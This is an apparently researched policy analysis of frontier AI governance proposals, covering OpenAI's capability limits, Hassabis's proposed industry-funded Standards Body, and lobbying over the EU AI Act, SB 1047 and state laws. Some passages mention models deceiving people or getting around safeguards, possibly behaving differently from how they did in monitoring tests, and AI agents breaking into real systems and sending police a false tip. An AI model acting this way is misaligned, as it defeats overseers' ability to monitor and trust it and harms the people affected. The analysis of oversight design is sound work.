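A shared limit would need a shared way of measuring, because companies divide text into tokens differently. For example, if laboratory A splits a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and laboratory B splits the same file into 800 tokens with an average loss of 1.25, both have a total loss of 1,000. They predict the file equally well, but A's perplexity is 2.72 and B's is 3.49. Dividing the total loss by the file's length in characters would solve this. The laboratories would also have to agree on a test text, since nobody outside OpenAI can test a model on OpenAI's private code.

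Any limit would also change the companies' incentives. Laboratories now want low perplexity, but under a limit they would want their models to look worse than they are, and they might leave material similar to the test text out of their training data. An inspector could make this harder by bringing a secret text and running the test on the company's own computers, so the model would never have to leave the building. The inspector would still need some way to be sure that the company had supplied its best model.

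The measure has gaps that are harder to close. Critics of OpenAI's proposal pointed out that the measure doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. It also doesn't compare models with people, which the limits are supposed to do. Nobody can tell from a score of 1.65 whether a model can outwit its supervisors, so somebody would have to test models at each level and decide what the score means in practice.

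### What the November post leaves open

OpenAI named no inspector or penalty and gave no figure for the first limit. It wanted society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it proposed no vote or decision-making body.

Suppose the laboratories agree to stop at a loss of 0.5 until they can show that people can still monitor their models. Laboratory A reaches 0.5 and stops. Laboratory B reaches 0.5, announces that its monitoring works and continues training to 0.4. If an outside body has to accept B's evidence before B continues, A does not fall behind while it waits for the verdict. If B may judge its own evidence, A falls behind because it was careful, which OpenAI says shared rules should prevent. The proposal does not work without a decision on who checks the evidence.

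Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a condition can be a real limit. All laboratories would have to stop for as long as none of them could show that its monitoring worked. But Downes is right that a limit would not restrict the companies much if they could loosen it by their own judgement.

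An outside judge might not be enough either. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticised making companies prove that their models are safe before they continue, though he was not writing about OpenAI in particular. In the version he discussed, before a company deploys a model, it argues that the model will not cause harm or escape human control, and it halts development if independent auditors are not convinced.

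He first objects that this acts too late. A driver heading for a cliff should not wait until the edge to brake, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. An AI company can also cause harm without deploying anything, for instance if someone steals its research. OpenAI's limits might address these problems better, because they apply to progress past a threshold and could stop a model before anyone deploys it.

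Westover's second objection, which is more serious for OpenAI, is that nobody currently knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while under heavy pressure to approve models, and companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval. OpenAI has a partial defence, because whether people can monitor a model is a narrower question than whether it is safe. Researchers can hide a forbidden task in a test and see whether the monitors catch it, though a model that passes such tests might behave differently when it matters.

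### Less power than in 2023, but sooner

The table shows who would make the five decisions about OpenAI's frontier models under each proposal.

| Proposal | Training | Release | Behaviour | Inspection | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global body with China (May) | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| Federal blueprint (2 June) | Company | Company | Company, after hearing advice | CAISI and certified assessors | Company |
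| International organisation (8 June) | Company, unless it can order a slowdown | Company | Company | Not stated | Company |
| US-led forum (July) | Company | Company, but the forum may limit whom it supplies | Company, perhaps within standards | Not stated | Company |
| Common standards (September) | Company | Company | Company, perhaps within standards | National institutes, if their governments require it | Company |
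| Capability limits (November) | Company, within the limits | Company | Company | Not stated | Company |

The 2026 blueprint keeps the audits and tests of the inspectorate that OpenAI described in 2023, but not the inspectorate's power to restrict deployment. It is even weaker than the licensing agency Altman asked the Senate for. The international proposals of 2026 consist mostly of standards, analysis and information sharing. Altman still cites the IAEA, but his plans now include little of the inspection that made it a natural comparison in 2023.

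In another respect, the blueprint would affect OpenAI more than the 2023 plan, which exempted everything the company sold at the time. It would require evaluations of the most capable models of the day, relying on an existing agency, CAISI, and OpenAI would have to publish the results. The requirement could apply to OpenAI's next flagship model as soon as Congress passed a law and CAISI had the staff.

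The November limits are closest to the yearly cap on capability that OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023. A yearly cap would let capability rise by a fixed amount each year even if no one had made the models safe, while the new limits would keep it from rising until someone had made them safe. The new design is better and potentially much stricter. OpenAI has now also suggested how to measure capability, which it had not done in 2023, but it still has not said who would have the authority to tell a company to stop.

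## Why did Hassabis propose an industry-funded US standards body?

Hassabis thinks AGI is probably only a few years away, and he wanted an organisation that could start testing frontier models within months. He had come to doubt that countries would agree on anything that quickly, but the United States could act alone, and the AI companies could pay for the staff and computers. He set out the plan in a short essay, "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age", on 14 July 2026. Unlike OpenAI's blueprint from the previous month, his plan would eventually let an outside body keep a model off the American market.

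### The plan

In the essay, Hassabis argued that companies and countries are racing so hard that AI is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. He is confident that researchers can solve the technical problems if they have enough time. His Standards Body would be a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, which brokers fund and a federal agency supervises. It would work roughly like this:

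1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as "Frontier-class". Models below the thresholds, such as those from start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. The developer of a frontier model voluntarily shares it with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for skills such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons. It also looks for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
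4. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.
5. The developer and the body work together on any critical weaknesses that appear after release.

The body would update its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first. It would initially consult the companies about them, but Hassabis wants it to later develop its own secret tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them. He would also encourage companies to publish technical details, vet important staff and spend enough on safety research. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

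Benchmarks have an advantage over a compute threshold because they measure what a model can do, however little compute its developer used. But if the body raises its benchmark threshold as models improve, it could exempt models that it would once have tested. Suppose it sets the threshold at 80 points on a hacking test. A year later the best models score 95, so it raises the threshold to 90. A start-up's new model that scores 85 is now exempt, although it is better at hacking than some models the body tested the year before. The body could avoid this by keeping a fixed threshold for dangerous skills, but Hassabis wrote only that it would update the benchmarks regularly.

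Hassabis told Axios he expected that within 18 months, open-source models might have today's hacking skills along with more serious biological and nuclear ones (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

The 30 days are also a maximum, so a company could hand over its model three days before launch and still comply with the plan. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule.

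### Why he started with the United States

In February 2025, Hassabis told Axios that AI rules have "to be international", because otherwise nations would compete with each other. Seventeen months later, he argued in the essay that the United States should go first because it had the economic and technical standing to do so. He hoped other countries would then agree on how to manage the worst risks.

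In the July interview with Axios, Hassabis gave a more immediate reason, calling the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call". After the Commerce Department's order in June, Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its models with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. A standards body would tell companies in advance what they had to do, and Google had as much to gain from that as its rivals.

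Before publishing his proposal, Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other laboratories and European officials. He wanted the body to be working by the end of the year. Kahn thought the design was politically astute, because the administration had repeatedly rejected a licensing regime. In his view, a body that started with voluntary tests, was somewhat independent of the government and cost taxpayers nothing had a better chance of being accepted.

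Industry funding would also help a standards body pay AI engineers' salaries. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had suggested a FINRA for AI in April, estimated that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. A body with 150 of them would need about $150 million a year for salaries, before it bought any computing power. Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much, as Thomas pointed out, but a private body can set its own salaries.

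### What Google would give up, compared with a CERN

The table applies the five decisions to each stage of the plan and to the strongest version of the "CERN for AGI" that Hassabis had described in interviews.

| Arrangement | Training | Release | Behaviour | Inspection | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tests | Company | Company | Company, after hearing advice | Company, which may decline to share | Company |
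| Compulsory tests | Company | Standards Body, for the US market | Shared, through the tests | Standards Body, before release | Company |
| Compulsory tests and a slowdown | Company, unless the body can order it to wait | Standards Body, for the US market | Shared, through the tests | Standards Body, before release | Company |
| CERN that replaces the companies' work | Project | Project | Project | Project, or a separate inspectorate | Project's members |

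At first, the tests would be voluntary, and Google could share a model for testing and release it whatever the results. Once the tests became compulsory, the body could block releases in the US, Google's most important market, and would have some influence over how Google designs its models. For example, Hassabis wants the assessments to check that a model writes out its reasoning in words people can read.

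Google would still own its models and keep the income from them. It could also train a model that failed the tests and use it internally, since the tests are required only before release. Thomas would require models for internal use to pass as well.

A CERN-style project that replaced the companies' own work would end the race between them. The Standards Body would let the race continue and check the results, and a month of testing before each release would do little to bring about the slow joint research Hassabis wanted from a CERN. The two proposals are compatible if he would have preferred the CERN but thinks the Standards Body is what he can get.

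Only the slowdown comes close to the purpose of the CERN proposal, and Hassabis gave it half a sentence. "Coordinating" a slowdown could mean anything from hosting a meeting to ordering companies to stop training. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law. According to Thomas, Congress would need to write an exception for cooperation on safety. In the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government special powers over industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability.

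### How independent is FINRA?

Rivals were unusually warm about the plan. Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella endorsed it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Their support is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can endorse voluntary tests without committing itself to anything.

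Critics pointed to FINRA's record, which Kahn reviewed. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it is supposed to protect. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement head, said its fines were so low that some larger brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. Whistleblowers have said it does little about bad brokers at the biggest firms.

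The most specific evidence comes from SLCG Economic Consulting, which studied FINRA's power to warn investors about high-risk firms by labeling them "restricted." FINRA did not label any firm in the first year, but SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label, based on records of customer complaints, regulatory trouble and ties to brokers from expelled firms. SLCG advises law firms that sue over securities, so it is not neutral, but the records it used are public.

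FINRA regularly fines, suspends and bars brokers, but the complaints by Bennett and the whistleblowers are mostly about how it treats large firms. That is a bad sign for an AI standards body, because nearly all of its members would be large.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a majority of the board to be independent. Winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and other experts would serve alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. This is his main answer to the worry about capture. In his essay, he had promised only that the board would include independent experts.

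A majority of independent members may not be enough to stop the industry from getting its way. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, according to Thomas. If all 22 vote and the industry governors vote the same way, they need only two public governors to win. So it matters who chooses the independent members, which Hassabis has not explained. Thomas suggests that a new member should need the support of most of the industry governors and most of the sitting independent ones. This would keep out people whom either side distrusts, but it would also let the companies reject anyone they expected to be tough on them. Thomas would rather have members with good judgement and experience of confronting companies than eminent scientists.

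The same board could protect the body from politicians. US presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a regulator inside the government may change direction after every election. Thomas argues that politicians would find it harder to control a private board whose members serve staggered terms of more than four years. This is probably the best reason to prefer a self-regulatory organisation to an agency, especially for people who distrust the government in power.

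### Who should pay the examiners?

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who compared the plan to bond issuers paying for their own ratings, proposed in their article for the Council on Foreign Relations that no AI company should pay for defining what "safe" means. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but public-interest institutions would do the testing. Each company would commit money and access to its models together, for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

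Thomas would keep industry funding but collect it from the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. If five laboratories each paid a fifth of the budget, any of them could threaten to withhold its share. A levy on computing would remove most of that threat, and foreign developers whose models run on American computers would contribute too. Companies could still influence the body in other ways, such as by offering its examiners better jobs.

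Hassabis has not answered the funding objection directly. His plans for secret tests and outside auditors would help a little, since a company could not prepare for the questions and outsiders would see some of the results. But an examiner who feared losing the company's money could still set a lenient standard for passing.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also raised a problem that FINRA has never had. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world, and its findings could themselves be national secrets. They want rules on what to classify to be in place before the first such finding, because otherwise the intelligence agencies might gradually take over the body.

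### A precedent from nuclear power

The nuclear industry's peer-review body may be a better model than FINRA. US utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 to police safety at their own plants (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). It has 300 staff and about 60 more people on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

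FINRA mostly deals with brokers who mistreat customers, and one broker's fraud rarely ruins the others. A serious reactor accident, by contrast, can turn the public against every nuclear plant in the country, so each operator has a selfish reason to want the others to be careful. AI companies are in a similar position, because there are few of them and a disaster caused by one company's model could lead governments to restrict them all. People who build frontier models would also notice bad practice that an outsider might miss.

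But utilities mostly serve different regions, so they can show each other how they work without losing customers. A Google engineer on loan to examine Anthropic's next model would see what Google most wants to know. INPO also supplements a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors and can shut them down, so it is a poor precedent for leaving the final decision to an industry body.

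INPO is also voluntary, and Camacho reported that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join. This would be a bigger problem in AI, where a new company can reach the frontier in a few years. And the utilities founded INPO only after an accident had frightened them, while Hassabis wants the AI companies to act before one happens.

### From voluntary to compulsory

Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern AI, understood the practical reasons for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones, Kahn reported. Hassabis has said the tests must first prove effective and robust, but he has not set a date or said who would decide. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warned that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks stop being useful when every model does well on them, and a model can change after it has passed. A company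 that wanted to delay compulsory testing could therefore truthfully argue that the tests were not yet good enough.

Congress would probably have to act too, since FINRA's power to punish brokers comes from a US law that requires nearly all of them to join. Thomas found that enforcement was the least developed part of the proposals for an AI version, and that they didn't cover who would check compliance or what would happen if a company disputed a result. He would let a company appeal to the board, then to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. He would also let the agency write a rule itself if the body failed to produce one on time.

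Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would skip the voluntary stage. In June he called for compulsory outside audits and for government power to block dangerous models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026). He would model the new agency on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can stop unsafe aeroplanes from taking off, and give it this power from the first day. Hassabis would first make sure that the tests work, and then give the decision to an industry-funded body under federal supervision. With bad tests, Amodei's agency would block some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones, but if a catastrophe is possible within a year or two, waiting for good tests could be worse. The two also differ over whom to trust, since officials might use a veto to punish a company they dislike, while a board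 with industry members might be too lenient with the industry. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, mocked Amodei's plan as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Sacks saw merit in Hassabis's version, however, and preferred it to direct government regulation. Amodei replied to his critics that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation slows technology down.

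Small companies worry instead that the largest developers will write rules only they can afford to follow. The exemption for non-frontier models protects most start-ups, but a start-up would lose it by building a sufficiently capable model. Hassabis would let the body set the threshold, and the existing companies would have seats on its board. Thomas would have the supervising agency set it, because the companies would be tempted to choose a threshold that suited them.

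### Would China or Europe follow?

Hassabis wants the tests to cover frontier models from any country, open or closed. The main incentive for a foreign company would be access to American customers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* noted that it was unclear why foreign companies would otherwise submit to American approval. China had called for a global organisation open to every country instead of one led by the United States. Hassabis also told Axios that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset", because it would show that a laboratory mattered. That might appeal to a young company looking for investors, but probably not to a Chinese company that already gets much attention.

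In the week after the essay appeared, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was almost as good as the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company like Moonshot ignored the Standards Body and published such a model for anyone to download, the body could not recall the files. Thomas would therefore require American businesses that offer the model to others to use only versions on a list of tested models. This would cover most corporate use in the United States, but a determined individual could still download the original, and the rule would not affect its use in other countries.

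Thomas would also deny foreign companies a vote. Their staff could not get the security clearances that some tests require, and he thinks Congress would never allow a Chinese firm to help write American rules. He is probably right about Congress, but a body that China cannot join as a member is unlikely to become the shared international standard Hassabis hopes for.

Europe is a more realistic prospect. Many countries already rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines, and Kahn thought a strict enough AI body could gain similar influence. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expected governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate before accepting an American body funded by American companies, and proposed reserving seats for allied governments from the start. Google's own policy paper in June instead proposed that each country test its own companies' models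 and accept the others' approvals. That could work between governments that trust each other's tests, but the United States and China may not.

Controlling access to the US market has no effect on a government that builds a model for its own army. Kahn pointed out that such a model would need no American customers and could still endanger people everywhere. An international inspectorate, which Hassabis used to mention alongside his CERN proposal, would at least be designed for this problem, unlike a body modelled on FINRA.

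### From chief executive to chair

On 5 August, three weeks after publishing the essay, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind. He became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and remained chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. He is a senior vice president and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the news.

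Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture", in a memo quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026). Pichai similarly wrote that Hassabis had been spending much of his time "engaging externally" and that the two had long discussed a role devoted to the future of AGI, as quoted in ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*.

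Three DeepMind engineers saw it differently. Speaking anonymously in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), they said power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the company's next flagship model, had missed three release deadlines, and several leading researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. One engineer said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google denied that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

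Peers gave a more flattering interpretation in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, describing the move as an elevation and connecting it to the question of who will succeed Pichai.

These explanations can all be partly true. Hassabis had been promoting his plan to governments for months, which fits the official account, but a wish for more time doesn't explain why nobody took over his title. The engineers' account fits the unfilled title and the late models better, but it rests on a few unnamed people who were unhappy with the change.

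Hassabis, the Standards Body's best-known supporter, now has more time to argue for it but less power to make Google cooperate. Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini, so he and Pichai would presumably decide whether to share a model 30 days early. In his own memo, Kavukcuoglu told staff that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

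### The campaign since August

Hassabis made his case at an AI summit in Dublin on 14 October. By then, AI agents had tried to break into the systems of real organisations, tampered with web pages to get restricted information and, in one automated test, sent the police a false tip. He called the recent incidents "early warning shots", as reported in The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). He argued that they had done limited harm only because the systems were not yet very powerful, and that serious incidents could follow within a year or two unless companies and governments did more to make AI secure.

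In Dublin, Hassabis proposed an international body to set standards for developing and using AI safely, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026). It would certify AI through a process proportionate to the risks and able to change quickly with the technology. He also stressed that regulation should leave room for AI's opportunities, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026).

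This sounds closer to his February 2025 view that rules had to be international than to the US-led body he proposed in July. He may have been describing the last stage of the July plan to a European audience. Certification would restrain a company only if some government kept uncertified models off its market, and he had named only the American market for that purpose.

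## What did OpenAI and Google lobby for?

While their leaders were describing agencies that did not exist yet, OpenAI and Google also lobbied on actual laws. From 2022 to 2025, both mostly argued against binding rules for their models. In 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory rules, but not for a government veto over model releases.

In the United States, the companies mainly complained that states were writing the rules. They warned of a "patchwork" of up to 50 different laws, with state officials in charge of matters such as biological weapons. In Europe, where the EU was writing one law for all its member countries, they objected to what the law would require.

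### The "high risk" label in Europe

Early drafts of the EU's AI Act set strict requirements for "high risk" systems, including transparency, traceability and human oversight. A program built only to sort job applications is fairly easy to classify, but a model like GPT-3 was harder because it could sort job applications and also write poems.

OpenAI's staff first met European Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they were worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high risk by default. In September, two months before ChatGPT came out, the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. TIME obtained it through freedom of information requests, and Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described what OpenAI wanted:

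1. The law should not treat a general-purpose model as high risk in itself. OpenAI wrote that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses.
2. Legislators should drop an amendment that put the label on systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work. OpenAI thought a separate duty to label AI-generated content was enough.
3. Developers should be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons, without first waiting for a long official assessment.
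4. Some uses in schools and hiring should escape the label, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.

The third request is hard to fault, since a developer that discovers its model giving out recipes for poison should fix the model that day. The first request mattered most to OpenAI's business because it determined whether the strict requirements applied to nearly everything the company made.

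OpenAI also had a broader reason to dislike checks before release. At a meeting in March 2023, it told Commission officials that it was very important to release a model and adjust it as people use it, which it called "learning by operating".

In June 2023, the European Parliament approved a version of the Act that left out both the amendment and the earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high risk. It instead gave developers of "foundation models", powerful models trained on large amounts of data, a shorter list of duties: preventing illegal content, disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material, and assessing risks. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI told TIME that it had supported making foundation models a separate category.

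It is hard to know how much OpenAI influenced this, since much larger companies wanted the same thing. Google and Microsoft had argued that the strictest duties should fall on whoever puts AI to a high-risk use rather than on the company that builds the general model. Parliament's text was also only a negotiating position, and the Act the EU adopted does regulate the most powerful models directly, by placing extra duties on those above the 10^25 compute threshold.

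Google's argument works better for some risks than for others. A hospital that uses a general model to decide which patients to treat first knows its patients and can check the results, so it makes sense to give it some of the responsibility. But if a model could teach anyone to make a biological weapon, there is no responsible customer to regulate. Only the developer can test for that danger before release, as Hassabis's Standards Body would eventually require.

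### Altman's remark about leaving Europe

On 24 May 2023, eight days after asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU over its planned AI Act. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he told reporters (Perrigo, 2023). He was concerned that the law might classify ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk, and said there were technical limits to what OpenAI could do. He didn't think the law was inherently flawed, and he wanted something between the traditional European and American approaches.

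Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, replied that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", according to Malay Mail (2023). Two days after his own remark, Altman tweeted that OpenAI had no plans to leave. DW quoted Altman as saying the draft would be "overregulating" but that he had heard legislators were going to pull it back.

Altman's full answer was milder than the headlines, since he said twice that OpenAI would try to comply. But such a remark can put pressure on people who are still drafting a law even if the company doesn't intend to leave.

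His objection also fits the exemption that OpenAI's leaders had proposed two days earlier, which would have covered both ChatGPT and GPT-4. In 2023, OpenAI fairly consistently wanted strict rules for future systems and light rules for the products it was selling.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a harder test of that position because it also targeted future systems. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The California Legislature's final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, along with expensive modified versions of them. By Epoch AI's estimates, no model had used that much compute when the legislature voted, so the bill would have exempted every model then on sale.

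For a model above the threshold, a developer would have had to do the following:

1. Before training, it would protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol with a procedure for testing the model. It would publish a redacted version, and California's attorney general could read the full one.
2. It could not release the model, or use it for anything except training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant disasters such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.
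3. From 2026, it would hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The attorney general could see the full report.
4. It would report safety incidents to the attorney general, who could sue a developer that broke the law.

The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers and created a Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the thresholds. But developers would not have needed approval to release a model. Each developer would have decided for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could have sued if he or she disagreed. This was weaker than the licence Altman had recommended to the Senate, which an agency could refuse in advance. The bill went further than OpenAI's 2023 blog post in one respect, because it clearly covered a company's internal use of its own model.

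OpenAI opposed it. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, OpenAI (2024) gave three main reasons:

- **National security:** Weapons of mass destruction are a matter for federal agencies, which have the expertise. States that hired their own specialists would be competing with those agencies for very few people.
- **Consistency:** One set of federal rules would encourage innovation and help the United States lead the development of global standards. A patchwork of state laws would not.
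- **California's economy:** The bill could slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state.

OpenAI still saw a role for states in matters such as biased hiring software, deepfakes and the construction of data centres.

The point about experts is generally sound, since even the federal government has struggled to hire enough people to test frontier models. It applies less well to SB 1047, which left testing to developers and most of the checking to private auditors. California would have needed some specialists to read the reports and advise its board, but not a testing laboratory.

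Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, because although Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the new board, he objected to a state being in charge of them and not to what they would do. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener also dismissed the warning that companies would leave California as a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any business that served Californians, wherever it was based.

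The weakest part of the letter was the alternative it proposed. Kwon pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, OpenAI's voluntary commitments to the White House, and three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. One bill would give the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, congressional backing. The other two were about access to research resources and AI education. None of them, as Kwon described them, would have required developers to undergo audits or hold back dangerous models. Wiener had told start-up founders that he had no confidence that the federal government would act, and two years later Congress had still not passed a law on frontier AI.

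Some people who had worked on these models wanted the bill. Supporters said at the time that more than a hundred current and former employees backed it, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, signed one statement, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signatories considered it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm.

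Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, also supported the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that he believed it would have prevented or exposed a 2022 incident in which Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. Anthropic's offer to support the bill if legislators made a number of changes shows that a frontier developer did not have to oppose it outright.

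Google opposed SB 1047, claiming in a letter to legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The Markup noted that the long letters from Google, Meta and Microsoft contained little about the bill's whistleblower protections, and Google declined to comment on those protections.

Both houses had passed the bill by 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The companies got the result they wanted, but Newsom did not accept OpenAI's main argument. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating national security risks from AI, and said a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. Newsom objected to the bill's threshold because small, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones, and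 because the bill applied the same strict standards to a large model whether or not anyone used it for something risky.

The first half of that objection would also apply to OpenAI's own 2023 plan, if its threshold were based on compute.

### Altman returns to the Senate

Altman asked for much less when he testified again on 8 May 2025. Donald Trump was president, and Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, opened it by attacking European regulation and praising the light rules of the early internet. Altman's written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), focused on chips, energy and data centres and did not mention a licence, a new agency or an international body.

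Altman's remark that one proposal would be "disastrous" drew the most attention, but accounts differ on which proposal he meant. According to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*, he meant a requirement for government approval before release, which would directly contradict his 2023 testimony. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described it as a requirement for developers to vet their own systems. The first account is more plausible, because OpenAI already tested its models before release and Altman boasted about this in his written statement.

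Altman was lukewarm even about voluntary standards. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that includes CAISI, needed to set standards for AI. The witnesses from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave said yes. Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

Altman agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on the risk, and he told another senator that there would have to be some guardrails. But he wanted an approach like the one the United States had taken to the internet, which he said had made the country flourish. Two years earlier, he had agreed with Senator Durbin that leaving online platforms alone had gone badly. When Senator Bernie Moreno asked at the 2025 hearing whether the internet age had done a good job of protecting children, Altman replied, "I would say not particularly."

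Altman gave two reasons for keeping rules light. He thought American models were the best in the world, but not by a huge amount. If the lead is only a few months, a regulator that takes three months to approve each model could use up most of it. He also wanted one light federal framework because companies would struggle to comply with 50 sets of rules, according to PBS's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing* (2025).

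Neither reason explains the change very well. Altman had worried about state laws and China for some time, and a federal licensing agency would have solved the problem of state laws. In 2023 he had also said that licensing was meant for when AI approached AGI. In his 2025 statement, he was confident that AGI would arrive during Trump's term, so by his earlier reasoning the case for a licence should have become stronger.

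### Asking the White House to override state laws

OpenAI also asked the Trump administration to protect it from state AI laws. In a March 2025 submission, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. He argued that China benefited when American companies had to comply with "overly burdensome state laws", as Fortune (2025) reported. State legislatures were considering 741 AI bills at the time, though some of these dealt with subjects other than frontier safety, such as discrimination by AI.

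The second submission, Lehane (2025), was sent on 27 October 2025 and was more precise. Most of it is about electricity, including a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. Near the end, Lehane suggested that Congress protect companies that voluntarily partnered with CAISI, for example by exempting them from state laws on the safety and security of frontier models.

Suppose a state requires every frontier developer to hire an outside auditor, and a developer becomes exempt by signing an agreement with CAISI. If CAISI then finds a serious problem in the developer's next model, the developer can still release it, because CAISI cannot block a release. The developer would have replaced a legal duty with a voluntary agreement, though it would have a reason to stay in the agreement because the state requirement would apply again if it left.

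California adopted SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, a month before this submission. OpenAI now lists SB 53 among the laws it has supported, but the proposal would presumably have exempted any company that worked with CAISI from the law.

Lehane's reason was that federal regulation should not get ahead of national standards for frontier models, which were still new. He also wanted CAISI to "guard against burdensome international regulations" by ensuring the United States was well represented in standards bodies. This was an odd request given that OpenAI's leaders had called for an international authority, although a company can want one global rule-maker and still oppose particular foreign rules.

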